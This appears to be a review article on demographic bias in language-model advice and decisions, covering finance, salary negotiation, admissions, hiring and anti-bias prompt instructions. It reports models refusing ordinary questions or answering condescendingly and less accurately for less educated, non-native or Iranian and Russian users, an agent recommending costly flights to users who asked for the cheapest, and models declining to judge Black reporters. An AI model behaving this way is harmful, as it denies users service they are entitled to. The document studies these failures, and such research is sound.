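The advice mostly improved on what respondents were doing. A third of them owned no company shares, either directly or through funds, whereas over 99 per cent of the simulated people owned shares at some point. In every age group, more than a fifth of respondents had less than $10,000 in financial wealth, but nearly everyone in the simulation had substantial savings by age 30.

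The advice was weaker after a job loss, when spending fell by about half even if the person had savings. The fall was smaller when the researchers replaced the respondents' messages with a detailed prompt that set out the person's finances and the economic assumptions. Results with Gemini 3 Flash were similar to those with GPT-5.2. All these results depend on the assumption that people do exactly what the chatbot recommends.

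### Age as a reason to hold fewer equities

In the simulation, people held about 65 per cent of their savings in equities on average, and the share fell after age 45. Standard economic theory supports a decline. A worker's wealth includes future pay as well as savings, and steady pay resembles a safe investment. If the worker should hold a fixed fraction k of this total in equities, then

- equity share of savings = k × (savings + value of future pay) / savings

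Suppose k is 30 per cent. A 45-year-old with savings of $300,000 and future pay worth $600,000 should hold $270,000 in equities, or 90 per cent of her savings. A 60-year-old with savings of $600,000 and future pay worth $150,000 should hold $225,000, or 37.5 per cent. The percentages differ even though both people have the same attitude to risk.

GPT-5.2's advice only roughly matched the researchers' economic model. Between 25 and 45, GPT-5.2 recommended lower equity shares than the economic model did, partly because it told young people to build an emergency fund first. After 45, its recommended share fell more gently with age than the economic model prescribes. Respondents' own equity shares were flat or rose with age, so the advice would still have moved most of them closer to what the economic model prescribes.

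The theory justifies using age only as a guide to future pay. A 60-year-old who expects to work until 75 has more pay to come than one who retires next year, so a good adviser would ask when the user expects to retire. The simulation doesn't isolate the effect of stating an age, because older simulated people also had different savings and used questions written by older respondents. A matched pair would differ in age but have the same savings and retirement date.

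### Splitting the gender difference

Choukhmane and colleagues then ran the simulation once with only women's messages and once with only men's, keeping pay changes and investment returns identical. Following the advice in reply to women's messages led to 4.1 per cent less wealth at age 60, or about $60,000 less. The amounts saved were nearly the same, but the share in risky assets, mainly equities, was 3.5 percentage points lower.

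This comparison can't show whether the women asked for something different or the model treated them differently. To separate the two, the researchers took the 83 per cent of messages that didn't mention the writer's gender and added "I am a man" or "I am a woman" at random. Some of the women's messages therefore carried a man's label, and the reverse. They then estimated

- risky share = D × (a woman wrote it) + S × (it has a woman's label) + an adjustment for age, income and employment

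where each bracket equals 1 if true and 0 if not. D came out at −0.92 percentage points and S at −0.54. Together they make a difference of 1.46 points, of which 63 per cent comes from what people wrote and 37 per cent from the label. The researchers summarise this as two thirds and one third. The standard errors leave room for doubt, since they are compatible with anything from about a fifth to a half for the label.

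The split also applies to a difference of 1.46 points, which is smaller than the 3.5 points found in the full set of messages. This experiment left out messages in which people had stated their own gender, and those showed a much larger difference.

Much of the two thirds could be useful tailoring. Men were more likely to mention stocks, while women were more likely to mention debt and bank deposits, and a person who asks about safe options should hear about them. But some of it could still be the model's response to gender. A message that starts with "I am a man" can read as if a woman wrote it, and Neplenbroek and colleagues found that a stated identity doesn't always override the one a model infers.

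The effect of the gender label is harder to defend. Choukhmane and colleagues leave open whether it reflects a reasonable inference about attitudes to risk or a stereotype. The label moves only about $540 of $100,000 in savings out of risky assets, but gender is a poor substitute for asking how much risk the user is willing to take.

### Money the model assumes

The agents that recommended more expensive flights to wealthy users could look up those users' finances, but a chatbot may have to guess them. In *The Indian Financial Automated Advice Bias (IFAAB) Dataset*, Kriti Mahajan (2026) had GPT-4o advise fictional Indians and estimate each person's wealth, monthly income and savings before and after following the advice. The 31,734 responses covered people who differed in gender, age, education, employment, caste and place of residence, none of which is a financial figure.

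In the part of the test without caste or district, GPT-4o assumed that men started with 264,700 rupees on average and women with 165,400, so the average for men was 60 per cent higher. The median was only 8 per cent higher, at 27,000 rupees for men and 25,000 for women. The averages depend heavily on some very large guesses, particularly for older people, so the medians better reflect what GPT-4o assumed about a typical man or woman.

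When the description included one of 777 districts, the average difference shrank to 2.5 per cent. Mahajan concludes that GPT-4o relies more on gender when it lacks geographic information. However, in her description of the dataset, the people with a district are all 25, whereas the others range from 18 to 70. Leaving out older people could have shrunk the difference by itself.

The district results are better evidence of a stereotype. GPT-4o assumed similar starting incomes for these young men and women, 10,000 and 9,300 rupees a month, but predicted that the advice would raise the men's income by about 9,800 rupees, to 19,800, and the women's by about 7,300, to 16,600.

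Whether the advice to men and women appeared to differ depended on how the text was measured. Keyword counts showed little difference in the topics raised. A language model that compared the answers found that they more often steered women towards cautious saving, self-help groups and work at home, and men towards investing and starting businesses. A human review of 200 cases matched 97 per cent of the model's judgements. Keyword counts may have missed the difference because they treat "business" the same whether the answer suggests sewing at home or founding a company.

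Caste clearly affected even the keywords. GPT-4o mentioned government schemes in 34 per cent of answers to people in the General category, 71 per cent for Scheduled Castes and 74 per cent for Scheduled Tribes, two groups that Indian law recognises as historically disadvantaged. This tailoring could be useful where a scheme gives those groups priority, but Mahajan's keywords include basic Jan Dhan bank accounts and Mudra business loans, which are open to people of any caste. So a poor applicant in the General category may miss out on help because the model treats her as not needing it.

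### What to ask for in a salary negotiation

In October 2026, Scripps News' *Interactive* reported that the same job candidate gets "very different salary advice" depending on gender. It cited a Harvard and MIT study of 86,000 AI responses, *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles* (Born, Curhan and Bowles, 2026). The study includes two experiments, and the size of the salary difference varies greatly by model.

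The first experiment used 6,000 open-ended requests from invented professionals who stated their gender. They were 35 or 45 years old and worked in marketing, information systems or consulting. Men received salary targets $2,408 higher on average.

The second experiment used 80,000 requests, split equally between four models, and conveyed gender through a first name and matching pronouns. All four models recommended more for men. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest difference, at $15,915, and Llama 3.3 70B the smallest, at $1,594. The average difference was $5,820, or roughly $2,500 without Claude. Born and colleagues put more weight on the consistent direction than on the average.

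Nothing about the job or the candidate's qualifications justified a lower target for women, so a woman who follows the advice gets worse service. FlowingData's *salary negotiation bias from chatbots* (2025) describes an earlier test by Sorokovikova, Chizhov and colleagues, in which five models also tended to suggest less to women. In one example in The Next Web (2025), OpenAI's o3 told a woman to request $280,000, but one answer to a woman and one to a man can exaggerate the difference and can't establish what is typical. The difference can be much smaller when models estimate a candidate's salary instead of advising a user. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, estimates were 0.98 to 2.82 per cent higher for résumés associated with men.

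Born and colleagues also examined what else the models told people to negotiate. In the open-ended experiment, 80 per cent of mentions of childcare support were in advice to women, and 61 per cent of mentions of stock options were in advice to men. These percentages don't measure how often the models made either suggestion. Standard benefits such as pensions and health insurance came up about equally for women and men.

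In the second experiment, the models ranked 25 possible terms, placing remote work and parental leave higher for women, and stock options and relocation assistance higher for men. The researchers asked 500 American adults how strongly they associated each term with a traditional breadwinner or caregiver. The models' gender differences followed these ratings, with a rank correlation of magnitude 0.71. Ranking exaggerates the conflict between goals, because moving parental leave up must move something else down, whereas a real candidate can ask for both leave and stock options.

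Born and colleagues argue that using a group's average to judge someone who has expressed no preference is statistical discrimination, even if the average is accurate. Their objection would therefore apply even if women on average care more about flexible work and the advice fits what many of them want. They add that people's preferences depend partly on the choices open to them. The model can also ask users what they want, so it doesn't need to rely on averages. It should mention flexible hours to any user who says they need to collect a child at three, whether that user is a woman or a man.

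### Large differences and consistent ones

Nair, Talaviya and colleagues (2026), in *RupeeBias*, tested nine models on questions about pay and freelance prices from Indian technology workers. The 39,150 prompts varied one attribute at a time, using 87 descriptions of caste, religion, region, gender, disability, and urban or rural location. For two answers a and b, the researchers calculated

- percentage difference = |a − b| / ((a + b) / 2) × 100

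The average was 20.2 per cent, about the difference between salaries of 1,000,000 and 1,225,000 rupees. Because the formula ignores direction, a model would also score high if its numbers varied widely whenever the wording changed.

Nair and colleagues therefore also measured consistency with Kendall's W, a statistic that is 1 if a model ranks the groups in the same order in every situation and close to 0 if the order keeps changing. The Indian model Sarvam 105B had the largest average difference, 37.9 per cent, but one of the least consistent orders. Claude Opus 4.7 had a smaller difference of 12 per cent and one of the most consistent orders, though its W was only 0.27 in English and 0.34 in Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English.

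Large, erratic differences mean that any user may get a poor estimate, whatever group she belongs to. Small, consistent differences are less noticeable to each user but can repeatedly disadvantage the same group. An audit that reported only the average difference would rank Claude Opus 4.7 well ahead of Sarvam 105B and would not show that Claude orders the groups more consistently.

### Where to study

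Shailya, Mishra and colleagues (2025) studied the effect of nationality in *Where Should I Study?* by asking three small open models to recommend universities for a master's degree. They sent 10,800 queries using 360 invented students, who covered every combination of 40 nationalities, three genders and three economic classes. The basic prompt gave these attributes and asked for three universities where the student had a good chance of acceptance.

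Depending on the model, between 52 and 80 per cent of the recommendations were in the United States or Britain. This doesn't by itself show that the models treated nationalities differently, since a model that gave all 360 students the same three American universities would have no gap between nationalities. The researchers criticise the models partly for tailoring their advice too little, by ignoring how far away or unaffordable a university might be.

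To measure this, they scored how accessible each university was:

- accessibility = e^(−λ × distance in kilometres)

The formula uses the distance between the two countries' capitals and sets λ at 0.0001 for rich students, 0.0005 for middle-class ones and 0.001 for poor ones. At 7,000 kilometres, a rich student's score is 0.50 and a middle-class student's is 0.03. The researchers wanted middle-class scores of 0.2 to 0.6 at about that distance, so their formula penalises distance much more than they intended. It also leaves out tuition, visas and scholarships. A distant university that offers full funding may cost a poor student less than a private one nearby, but would score close to zero.

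The gender results are easier to interpret. The models steered women towards social sciences and development studies, men towards engineering and computer science, and transgender students towards gender studies and social work. The basic prompt didn't state the student's subject, so the models had to guess it, and gender was one of the few clues. A useful adviser would have asked what the student was studying before naming a degree.

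These models had only 7 to 8 billion parameters and are old by current standards. The results are a reason to test admissions chatbots that run on small models, but they are weak evidence about the largest models.

### Wrong answers for some users

A user's background can also affect whether an answer is correct. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, a paper presented at the AAAI artificial intelligence conference in January 2026, tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 on two sets of questions with known answers, one on science and one on common misconceptions. The researchers put a short biography of the user before the questions and varied the user's education, command of English and country of origin (MIT News, *Study: AI chatbots provide less-accurate information to vulnerable users*).

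All three models were significantly less accurate for users with less formal education and for non-native English speakers. Accuracy fell most for users in both groups. Among equally educated users from the United States, Iran and China, Claude 3 Opus did significantly worse for Iranians on both sets of questions.

Claude 3 Opus refused to answer nearly 11 per cent of questions from less educated non-native speakers, compared with 3.6 per cent when given no user biography. The researchers found condescending, patronising or mocking language in 43.7 per cent of its refusals to less educated users, compared with under 1 per cent for highly educated users. It refused to answer some questions about nuclear power, anatomy and historical events for less educated Iranians and Russians, but answered the same questions correctly for other users.

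Simpler vocabulary for someone still learning English would be useful tailoring, but a false answer or a refusal to explain anatomy is worse service, whatever the reason. These models date from 2023 and 2024, so the figures don't describe current chatbots. The method would still work on newer models if the questions were hard enough that they got some wrong.

### How little the tests of tone show about age

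Two recent studies varied the user's age and looked at how models phrased their advice. One of them, *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* (Amiri-Margavi, Gholami Davodi and colleagues, 2026), put 30 career questions to GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 70B. Each question came from eight kinds of user, covering every combination of younger or older, male or female, and born in the United States or immigrant. Neither model refused any question. GPT-4 hedged more with younger men than with older women born in the United States, and the difference was statistically significant.

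The difference is tiny, however. The paper defines its scores as hedging words per 100 words, but every average it reports is a multiple of one thirtieth, which suggests that the scores are counts per answer. If so, GPT-4 used 22 hedging words across 30 answers to younger American-born men and 12 across 30 answers to older American-born women, a difference of a third of a word per answer. If the scores are per 100 words, the difference is still only about half a word per answer.

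The differences could also be due to chance. The researchers compared 28 pairs of groups on four measures for two models, which makes 224 tests, and didn't correct for the number of tests. About 11 would look significant at the usual 5 per cent level even if no group differed. They collected only one answer per question for each kind of user, and describe the results as exploratory. Hedging isn't always a fault either, since "you might ask for a promotion" can be better advice than "demand one" for someone who has just started work.

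Kondrup and Imouza (2025), in *Dr. Bias*, had Llama 3 8B answer 42,000 medical questions from children, teenagers, adults and older people of different sexes and ethnic groups. They report no results by age, so the study doesn't show whether older patients get different advice. Answers to intersex patients were harder to read, with a Flesch score of −3.5, compared with 4.8 for women and 5.9 for men. Among the ethnic groups, answers to American Indian or Alaska Native patients were the hardest to read.

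Medical advice that is harder to read serves patients worse if they can't follow it, but all of these scores indicate extremely difficult text. Part of the difference may also come from the formula, because an answer that repeats "American Indian or Alaska Native" has longer words and sentences than one that repeats "Asian", even if the medical explanation is identical. Removing the group's name before calculating the score would test this.

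Kearney and colleagues provide better evidence on age. They found that models were less likely to advise older users to seek medical care. This could be serious, because the risk of many illnesses rises with age, which would usually be a reason for more caution.

### Evidence from real conversations

Invented users state their attributes in one neat sentence, which real users seldom do. OpenAI's *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* was an early attempt to use real conversations. The researchers took requests that people had sent to ChatGPT and had the model answer them for users with different names. They then used another language model to look for patterns in the answers, so that people didn't have to read all the private conversations. Outside researchers can't repeat the test on the same data, and a name reveals much less about a user than a long chat history does.

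Later studies have made different parts of the conversation realistic. Kearney and colleagues used real chat histories but wrote the final questions themselves. Choukhmane and colleagues had ordinary people write the questions, but they wrote them for a survey, and the model replied only once. Born and colleagues based their open-ended requests on what professionals had typed into a negotiation coach during executive courses, but assigned the gender themselves.

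Measuring only a model's first answer misses how the rest of the conversation may change the advice. A woman who gets cautious investment advice may reply that she can tolerate losses, and the model may then recommend the portfolio it would have recommended to a man. Or she may accept the first answer, not knowing what a man would have been told. An experiment could test this by giving volunteers a first answer written for a man or a woman, letting them continue the conversation, and comparing the advice they end up with.

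Choukhmane and colleagues and Born and colleagues both leave the question of whether people act on the advice to future work. A salary target that is $2,400 too low costs a woman nothing if she checks what similar jobs pay and asks for more, but if she accepts it and gets the lower salary, later percentage raises will widen the difference.

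## Telling the model to ignore the attribute

The easiest way to try to close a gap is to add a sentence to the prompt. A woman preparing to negotiate her salary can tell the chatbot to disregard her gender, and a bank can tell its model to disregard nationality. Neither needs access to the model's inner workings. But models don't always follow even simple requests. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, recommended expensive flights to wealthy users who had asked for the cheapest. An instruction to ignore an attribute is harder to follow, because the model has already read the attribute and must give the answer it would have given without it.

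An instruction to ignore an attribute can fail by having no effect or by working only in the setting where it was tested. It can also overcorrect, reversing the gap between groups or changing the answers for everyone.

### How people word the instruction

Tamkin and colleagues wrote several instructions for their 70 decisions, and later studies have copied or adapted them. They fall into four main kinds:

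- An appeal to importance. The user writes that it is "really important" that demographic characteristics do not influence the decision. Two variants repeat "really" two and four times.
- A legal warning. The user adds that discrimination for or against historically disadvantaged groups would have "negative legal ramifications".
- An imagined redaction. The user explains that the full profile appears only because of a "technical quirk", and asks the model to decide as it would if it had seen a version without protected characteristics.
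- Reasoning about bias first. The model thinks aloud about how to avoid stereotypes before it answers. One variant also tells the model that its own biases tend to favour groups that have suffered discrimination in the United States.

These kinds of instruction overlap. The instruction to imagine a redaction also includes a statement that using protected characteristics is illegal, so a good result with it doesn't show which part of the text mattered.

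### Why a small gap is not enough

In Claude 2.0, the legal warning and the imagined redaction worked best. Each left an average discrimination score of about 0.15 across seven attributes. If the reference person has a 50 per cent chance of a "yes", a score of 0.15 gives the person being compared a 54 per cent chance. The model's decisions also correlated at about 0.92 with those it made without the instruction.

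The correlation matters because a model that gave everyone the same answer would also have a discrimination score of zero, but would be useless to a lender. A high correlation shows that the model favours mostly the same applications after the instruction as before it.

Even so, a correlation can miss a change that affects everyone equally. If an instruction lowered every applicant's log-odds by 1, the old and new log-odds would be perfectly correlated, yet an applicant's 50 per cent chance would fall to 27 per cent. The original decisions are also an imperfect standard because they already include the effect of the attribute. A better standard is the model's decisions on text that omits the attribute.

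Tamkin and colleagues found that rewriting the question in another style, such as a formal list or an emotional plea, changed the discrimination score about as much as switching instructions did. An instruction that works with one style of prompt might therefore not work with another.

### When a real employer's text brings the gap back

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested whether anti-bias instructions still work when the prompt resembles one that an employer might use. They took 111 real résumés for jobs in information technology, and presented each under names and pronouns that suggested a Black or White man or woman. The model had to decide whether to interview the candidate. Every prompt contained one of four instructions:

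- a short reminder that discrimination is illegal
- a version of Tamkin and colleagues' legal warning
- advice to check for hidden assumptions, such as a requirement that the job doesn't really need
- a long statement on fair hiring, which warns that favouring any group replaces one bias with another

In the simple setting, the prompt contained little besides the instruction and the résumé. In the realistic setting, Karvonen and Marks added the employer's name, a description of its culture from its careers page and, for some employers, the job's location. Some prompts also had a selectivity rule, which told the model that more than 200 people had applied for 10 interviews and that it should accept only about the top 10 per cent.

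The table gives the interview rate for Black candidates minus the rate for White candidates, in percentage points, averaged over the four instructions. The realistic prompts for this table used Meta's name and text about its culture.

| Model | Résumé only, yes or no | Meta text, yes or no | Meta text, reasoning first | Meta text and top 10% rule, reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.1 | 6.6 | 3.8 | 4.6 |
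| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.5 | 8.4 | 0.1 | 7.4 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1.1 | 8.9 | – | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | – | – | 2.4 | 7.8 |

With only the résumé, the race gap was close to zero. Adding Meta's text raised it to between 6.6 and 8.9 points. Karvonen and Marks report that the gap disappeared when the models gave a sentence or two of reasoning before answering, although GPT-4o's average gap was still 3.8 points. Adding the selectivity rule then brought the gap back, most clearly in Gemini. The Claude results are harder to compare across the table because the reasoning tests used an older model. Claude 4 Sonnet rejected nearly everyone under the selectivity rule.

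When a clear gap appeared, it favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men. The gender gaps were generally smaller, but GPT-4o already favoured women by almost 4 points in the simple setting. Among the open models, Mistral Small 24B changed the most, with its race gap rising from about 2 points to almost 12. With the same realistic detail added, Gemma-2 27B's gap rose only from about 0.4 points to about 2.

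Some of the increase could reflect lower acceptance rates, because the gap between groups can't be large when a model accepts nearly everyone. Claude 4 Sonnet accepted about 84 per cent of candidates in the simple setting and 68 per cent with Meta's text. But its gap also grew from about 0.08 to 0.41 in log-odds, which largely correct for this effect.

The experiment had no condition without an anti-bias instruction, so it can't show whether the instructions narrowed, widened or had no effect on the gap in the realistic setting. It does show that an employer who tested an instruction on résumés alone would have been wrong to rely on it once the prompt described the company.

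### No wording was best everywhere

The averages hide large differences between the four instructions. With Meta's text, Mistral Small had a race gap of 4 points under the legal warning and 13 to 15 points under the other three instructions. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a gap of 11 points under the same warning, about twice its gap under the advice on hidden assumptions. With the short legal reminder, GPT-4o had a race gap of only 1 point but a gender gap of 8 points, so an employer who chose that reminder by looking only at race would have missed the larger gender gap.

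Under the selectivity rule, GPT-4o accepted 12.6 per cent of Black candidates and 6.3 per cent of White ones when given the advice on hidden assumptions. The gap was only about 6 points, but Black candidates were twice as likely to get an interview.

Karvonen and Marks suspected that the company text was leading the models to favour Black and female candidates. Meta's page, for example, mentioned "people from all backgrounds" and the need for many different voices. They deleted those passages and kept the rest, which covered matters such as long-term impact and respect for colleagues. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash still favoured the same groups by similar amounts, so the deleted passages were not the main cause. The remaining text still included phrases such as "Serve everyone", and the experiment didn't identify which part of the text brought the gap back.

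The instructions also failed when the résumé only hinted at race. Karvonen and Marks replaced the names with membership of an alumni network from either a historically Black college or a predominantly White university in the same city. Gemma-3 12B and Mistral Small favoured the candidates linked to the Black colleges by an average of 7.6 points. The models treated otherwise identical candidates differently after being told not to discriminate, although a college can suggest more than race. Karvonen and Marks instead recommend internal editing, which changes the model's activations while it runs.

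### Hiring tests where the instruction did little

The Japanese hiring test in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* compared scores with and without an instruction to ignore gender. Without it, five models scoring candidates from 1 to 10 gave women's names 0.162 points more than men's on the same résumés. The researchers then told the models, in Japanese, to disregard the candidate's name and gender completely and not to infer gender from the name. The advantage shrank by only 0.023 points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from a reduction of 0.068 points to an increase of 0.021. The instruction may therefore have removed up to about two fifths of the advantage, or none of it.

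The instruction somewhat weakened the preference for women in GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, but Llama 3.3 70B had a significant preference for women only with the instruction. The researchers tried only one wording, so another might have worked better.

*Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tested two wordings of this instruction in a simulated hiring task, and neither consistently produced less bias than the ordinary prompt. Both reduced bias most in pay, where the models favoured men, but neither eliminated the gap. The study also measured how much each instruction reduced hiring overall, which is a useful check because narrowing a gap by rejecting more people from every group is a poor remedy.

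### Age, nationality and newer models

Most tests of instructions to ignore an attribute concern race or gender. Huijzer and Chen (2025), in *Discrimination by LLMs*, tested an attribute closer to nationality in a project with the Dutch employment agency UWV. They adapted the 70 decisions to people aged 25, 45 or 65 from six backgrounds, including Dutch, Turkish, Moroccan and Mexican. They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o in English and Dutch with five instructions, which used equality rules, warnings about the consequences for the person, an expert role, and combinations of these.

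The most consistent instruction combined equality rules with an expert role and a step-by-step procedure. It reduced the difference between the most and least favoured groups by about 27 per cent on average. Across all the instructions, the average reduction was 14.6 per cent when the prompt stated the person's background and gender, and 8.9 per cent when only a name suggested them. Instructions may therefore help less when the attribute is harder to spot. These figures combine age, gender and background, so they don't show how well the instructions worked for any one of them.

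*Bias after Prompting* (2025), whose categories include age and nationality, compared several debiasing prompts. None consistently stopped a model's existing biases from carrying over into its answers.

In their study of pay and freelance prices in India, Nair and colleagues tested a much shorter instruction on newer models. They asked the models to make sure that the response was "fair and unbiased". This usually reduced the average percentage difference between groups. The effect was modest for Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, whose differences were already small. GLM 5.1's differences grew in both English and Hinglish. Because the measure doesn't show which group received the higher estimate, a reduction could mean that a model's estimates became less erratic rather than fairer to a particular group.

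None of these studies isolates the effect of nationality in a model released in 2026, so a bank can't rely on them to show that telling its current model to ignore nationality will work.

### When the instruction overshoots

In *Can Fairness Be Prompted?*, Rotar, Rampisela and Maistro (2026) tested three bias-aware prompts on small open models that recommended jobs and news. They gave a model ten jobs or articles from a real person's history and asked for five recommendations for "this user". They then replaced "this user" with "her", "him" or "them", or with a role that suggests an age, such as "a college student" or "a senior citizen". One bias-aware prompt told the model to act as an unbiased recommender, one asked it to reflect on possible biases, and one named the attribute that should not bias the answer.

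For each pronoun or role, the researchers measured how similar the recommendations were to those for "this user". They then calculated

- spread = highest average similarity − lowest average similarity

They also calculated the standard deviation of the similarities across groups. In job recommendations, asking Llama 3.1 8B to reflect on bias reduced it by 74 per cent for the age roles, from 0.208 to 0.054. But for Gemma 2 9B, each of the three prompts nearly tripled the standard deviation across pronouns, from 0.061 to between 0.167 and 0.180.

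A low spread doesn't always mean that the attribute has little effect. The spread would be zero if every group's recommendations differed from those for "this user" by the same amount. Something like this happened with age in the news test, where mentioning any of the roles changed the recommendations almost completely. Rotar and colleagues warn that the low spreads there are not a sign of fairness.

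The clearest overshoot came from the prompt that named the attribute. Telling the model not to be biased with regard to gender greatly increased the number of stories about women's sport and women's achievements recommended to a user described as "her", but hardly changed the recommendations for "him" and "them". A woman who reads mostly about the economy would get worse recommendations because of an instruction meant to protect her.

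An instruction to ignore the attribute can also move decisions away from what the model would decide without seeing it, even while narrowing the gap between groups. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (Christian and Mazor, 2026) measured this with 65 scenarios adapted from Tamkin and colleagues. It compared the model's log-odds of "yes" when the text gave the person's race and gender with its log-odds when the text left both out and used "they". The table gives the average absolute difference between the two.

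| What the prompt added | Qwen2.5 7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Do not discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Decide as if you did not know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |

The instructions partly reduced average differences between groups, though both models still favoured Black people. But every instruction moved individual answers further from those the models gave when race and gender were left out. Asking a model to decide as if it didn't know these attributes was the worst of the three, although it resembles the imagined redaction that did well on Claude 2.0. It also made the models much more likely to say "yes", particularly in scenarios where they would otherwise have said "no".

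In some scenarios the gap reversed. GPT-4.1 originally favoured men for a scholarship by an average of 0.67 in log-odds. When told to decide as if it didn't know the applicant's race and gender, it favoured women by 1.95. Reversals like this can cancel out in an average over many decisions, making the instruction look more successful than it was.

These distances are in log-odds, so they don't show how many decisions changed. Some of the extra distance may also come from the added text itself, since any rewording can shift a model's answers.

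Christian and Mazor then let the models send a redacted scenario to a fresh copy of themselves. When told to ignore race and gender, GPT-4.1 used this option in only 24 per cent of cases, and a third of its requests still contained gendered pronouns. The researchers then gave the models the answer to a properly redacted version. Both models usually followed it, and the differences by race and gender were no longer significant. Showing a model the redacted text in the same conversation also left no significant differences between groups, but the answers were further from the blind ones than with no instruction at all. The full profile has to be kept out of what the model reads, and an instruction can't do that.

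### How an organisation can test its own instruction

A bank that already tests its model on altered copies of past applications can extend that test to look for all three failures. The prompt should include the lending policy, any quota and the usual answer format, because Karvonen and Marks found that these details can make a gap reappear. Each application needs a Canadian version, a Nigerian version and a version that leaves out nationality. Another version should change something that ought to affect the decision, such as the size of the applicant's debts. The bank then runs every version without an instruction to ignore nationality, and again with several wordings of that instruction.

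These invented approval rates show what the results might look like:

| Instruction | No nationality | Canadian | Nigerian | Canadian, debts doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 64% | 56% | 38% |
| Wording A | 60% | 64% | 57% | 38% |
| Wording B | 61% | 61% | 60% | 35% |
| Wording C | 60% | 54% | 65% | 30% |
| Wording D | 91% | 92% | 91% | 89% |

Wording A has almost no effect, and wording C overcorrects. Wordings B and D both reduce the gap to one point, but only B keeps the model useful. With D, the model approves nearly everyone, and doubling the applicant's debts hardly changes its answer.

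The bank should also vary facts that are closely related to nationality. A residence permit that expires in six months may be a proper reason for caution about a five-year loan, and a model told to ignore nationality might disregard the permit too. Changing only the expiry date would show whether the date still affects the model's answer.

Running some prompts twice unchanged shows how much of the variation is random. *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (2026) tested models that assess call-centre staff. Changing details that should have been irrelevant altered 5.4 per cent of Claude 4 Sonnet's judgements, while repeating the same prompt altered 1.3 per cent. For DeepSeek-R1, the figures were 10.9 and 9.0 per cent, so most of its changes could be random.

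Measuring the effect of an instruction takes more runs than measuring a gap, because the effect is the difference between two gaps. With an approval rate of 60 per cent and 1,000 independent runs of each version, the standard error is about 2.2 points for one gap and about 3.1 points for the difference between two, so an instruction that halved an 8-point gap would be hard to distinguish from one that did nothing. With 4,000 runs of each version, the standard error of the difference falls to about 1.5 points.

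If the bank tries several wordings, the smallest gap may be partly due to chance, so the bank can choose a wording using half of the applications and check it on the other half. It should also count answers that give no assessment, because an instruction can make a model stop assessing people. The bank should test again if the model, lending policy or answer format changes.

If the bank can remove nationality from applications for the test, it can often do the same for real decisions, and then it may not need an instruction, though proxies for nationality may remain. An instruction is more useful when nationality has to stay in the text, for example because the same prompt asks the model to check the applicant's visa.

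## Refusing to judge a person, and the tests that miss it

A model can avoid using someone's race by not judging that person at all. This discards whatever the person had to say, even though it looks impartial. Arnold, Calvo and colleagues (2026) measured how often models do this, and what is lost when they do, in *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models*. "Invisibilization" is a Latin American term for leaving Afro-descendant and Indigenous people out of the categories used to count a society's population. The researchers used a game of chance because probability theory determines how much each piece of information in it is worth, whereas nobody can work that out exactly for a reference letter or a patient's account of her pain.

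### A report about a coloured chip

The game has two urns, one red and one blue. In each urn, a share p of the chips match the urn's colour, with p above one half. The model knows p and how likely each urn is to be chosen, and it sees one chip from the chosen urn. Another participant, the reporter, draws a second chip from the same urn and announces its colour. The model must state how reliable the reporter is, explain that number in two or three sentences, and then estimate the probability that the chosen urn is red. The reports are true 80 per cent of the time, but the prompt doesn't include this figure.

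If q is the probability that a report is true, hearing "red" multiplies the odds of the red urn by

- [pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)] / [(1 − p)q + p(1 − q)]

The numerator is the chance of hearing "red" if the urn is red, either because the chip is red and the reporter tells the truth, or because it is blue and the reporter doesn't. The denominator is the chance of hearing "red" if the urn is blue.

Suppose p is 0.7 and both urns are equally likely. If the model draws a red chip, its probability for the red urn should rise from 50 to 70 per cent. A red report with a reliability of 0.8 should then raise it to 79 per cent, and one with a reliability of 0.6 should raise it to 73. But with a reliability of 0.5, a red report is equally likely from either urn, so the probability stays at 70 per cent, as if the reporter had said nothing. Arnold and colleagues therefore count a session as declined when the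 model states a reliability of exactly 0.5.

Declining to judge, by answering 0.5, seems to be a separate response rather than the low end of distrust, since at most 1.4 per cent of answers in any configuration fell between 0.5 and 0.6. The prompt had described 0.5 as "no information", which may have encouraged that answer. Without that description, models declined less often, but they still declined to judge 27 per cent of Black reporters and 3 per cent of white ones.

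The game has an exact answer for how to combine the evidence, but not for how far to trust a stranger. A model can reasonably start at one half when it has no information about a reporter. That doesn't justify starting there more often with Black reporters than with white ones, because the chips and reports are the same for both.

### What declining costs the reporter

The researchers varied only the description of the reporter. There were 22 versions, including "another participant", "another participant, who is left-handed", "a French participant" and "a Black male professor". They ran each one 30 times on ten configurations of OpenAI and Anthropic models, for 6,600 sessions in total. For each description they calculated

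- decline rate = share of sessions in which the stated reliability is exactly 0.5
- mean trust = average stated reliability in the other sessions
- deficit = decline rate × (mean trust − 0.5)
- overall reliability = mean trust − deficit

GPT-5.6 Luna, which OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) describes as the fastest and most affordable of its three tiers, showed the largest racial difference when set to high reasoning effort. It declined to assess 46 per cent of Black reporters and 9 per cent of white ones. When it did assess them, it rated Black reporters slightly more reliable, at 0.85 compared with 0.81. Subtracting the deficits of 0.162 for Black reporters and 0.027 for white ones leaves overall reliabilities of 0.69 and 0.78.

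The difference between the deficits is 0.135, but Luna's extra trust in the Black reporters it assessed offsets about 0.04 of this, leaving an overall gap of 0.094. An average of every answer would show a modest disadvantage for Black reporters without revealing that Luna ignored almost half of them, and would become a small advantage if it covered only the assessed sessions. With male professors, the two effects cancelled out. Luna declined to assess the Black professor 27 per cent of the time and the white one 10 per cent, but both had an overall reliability of 0.77.

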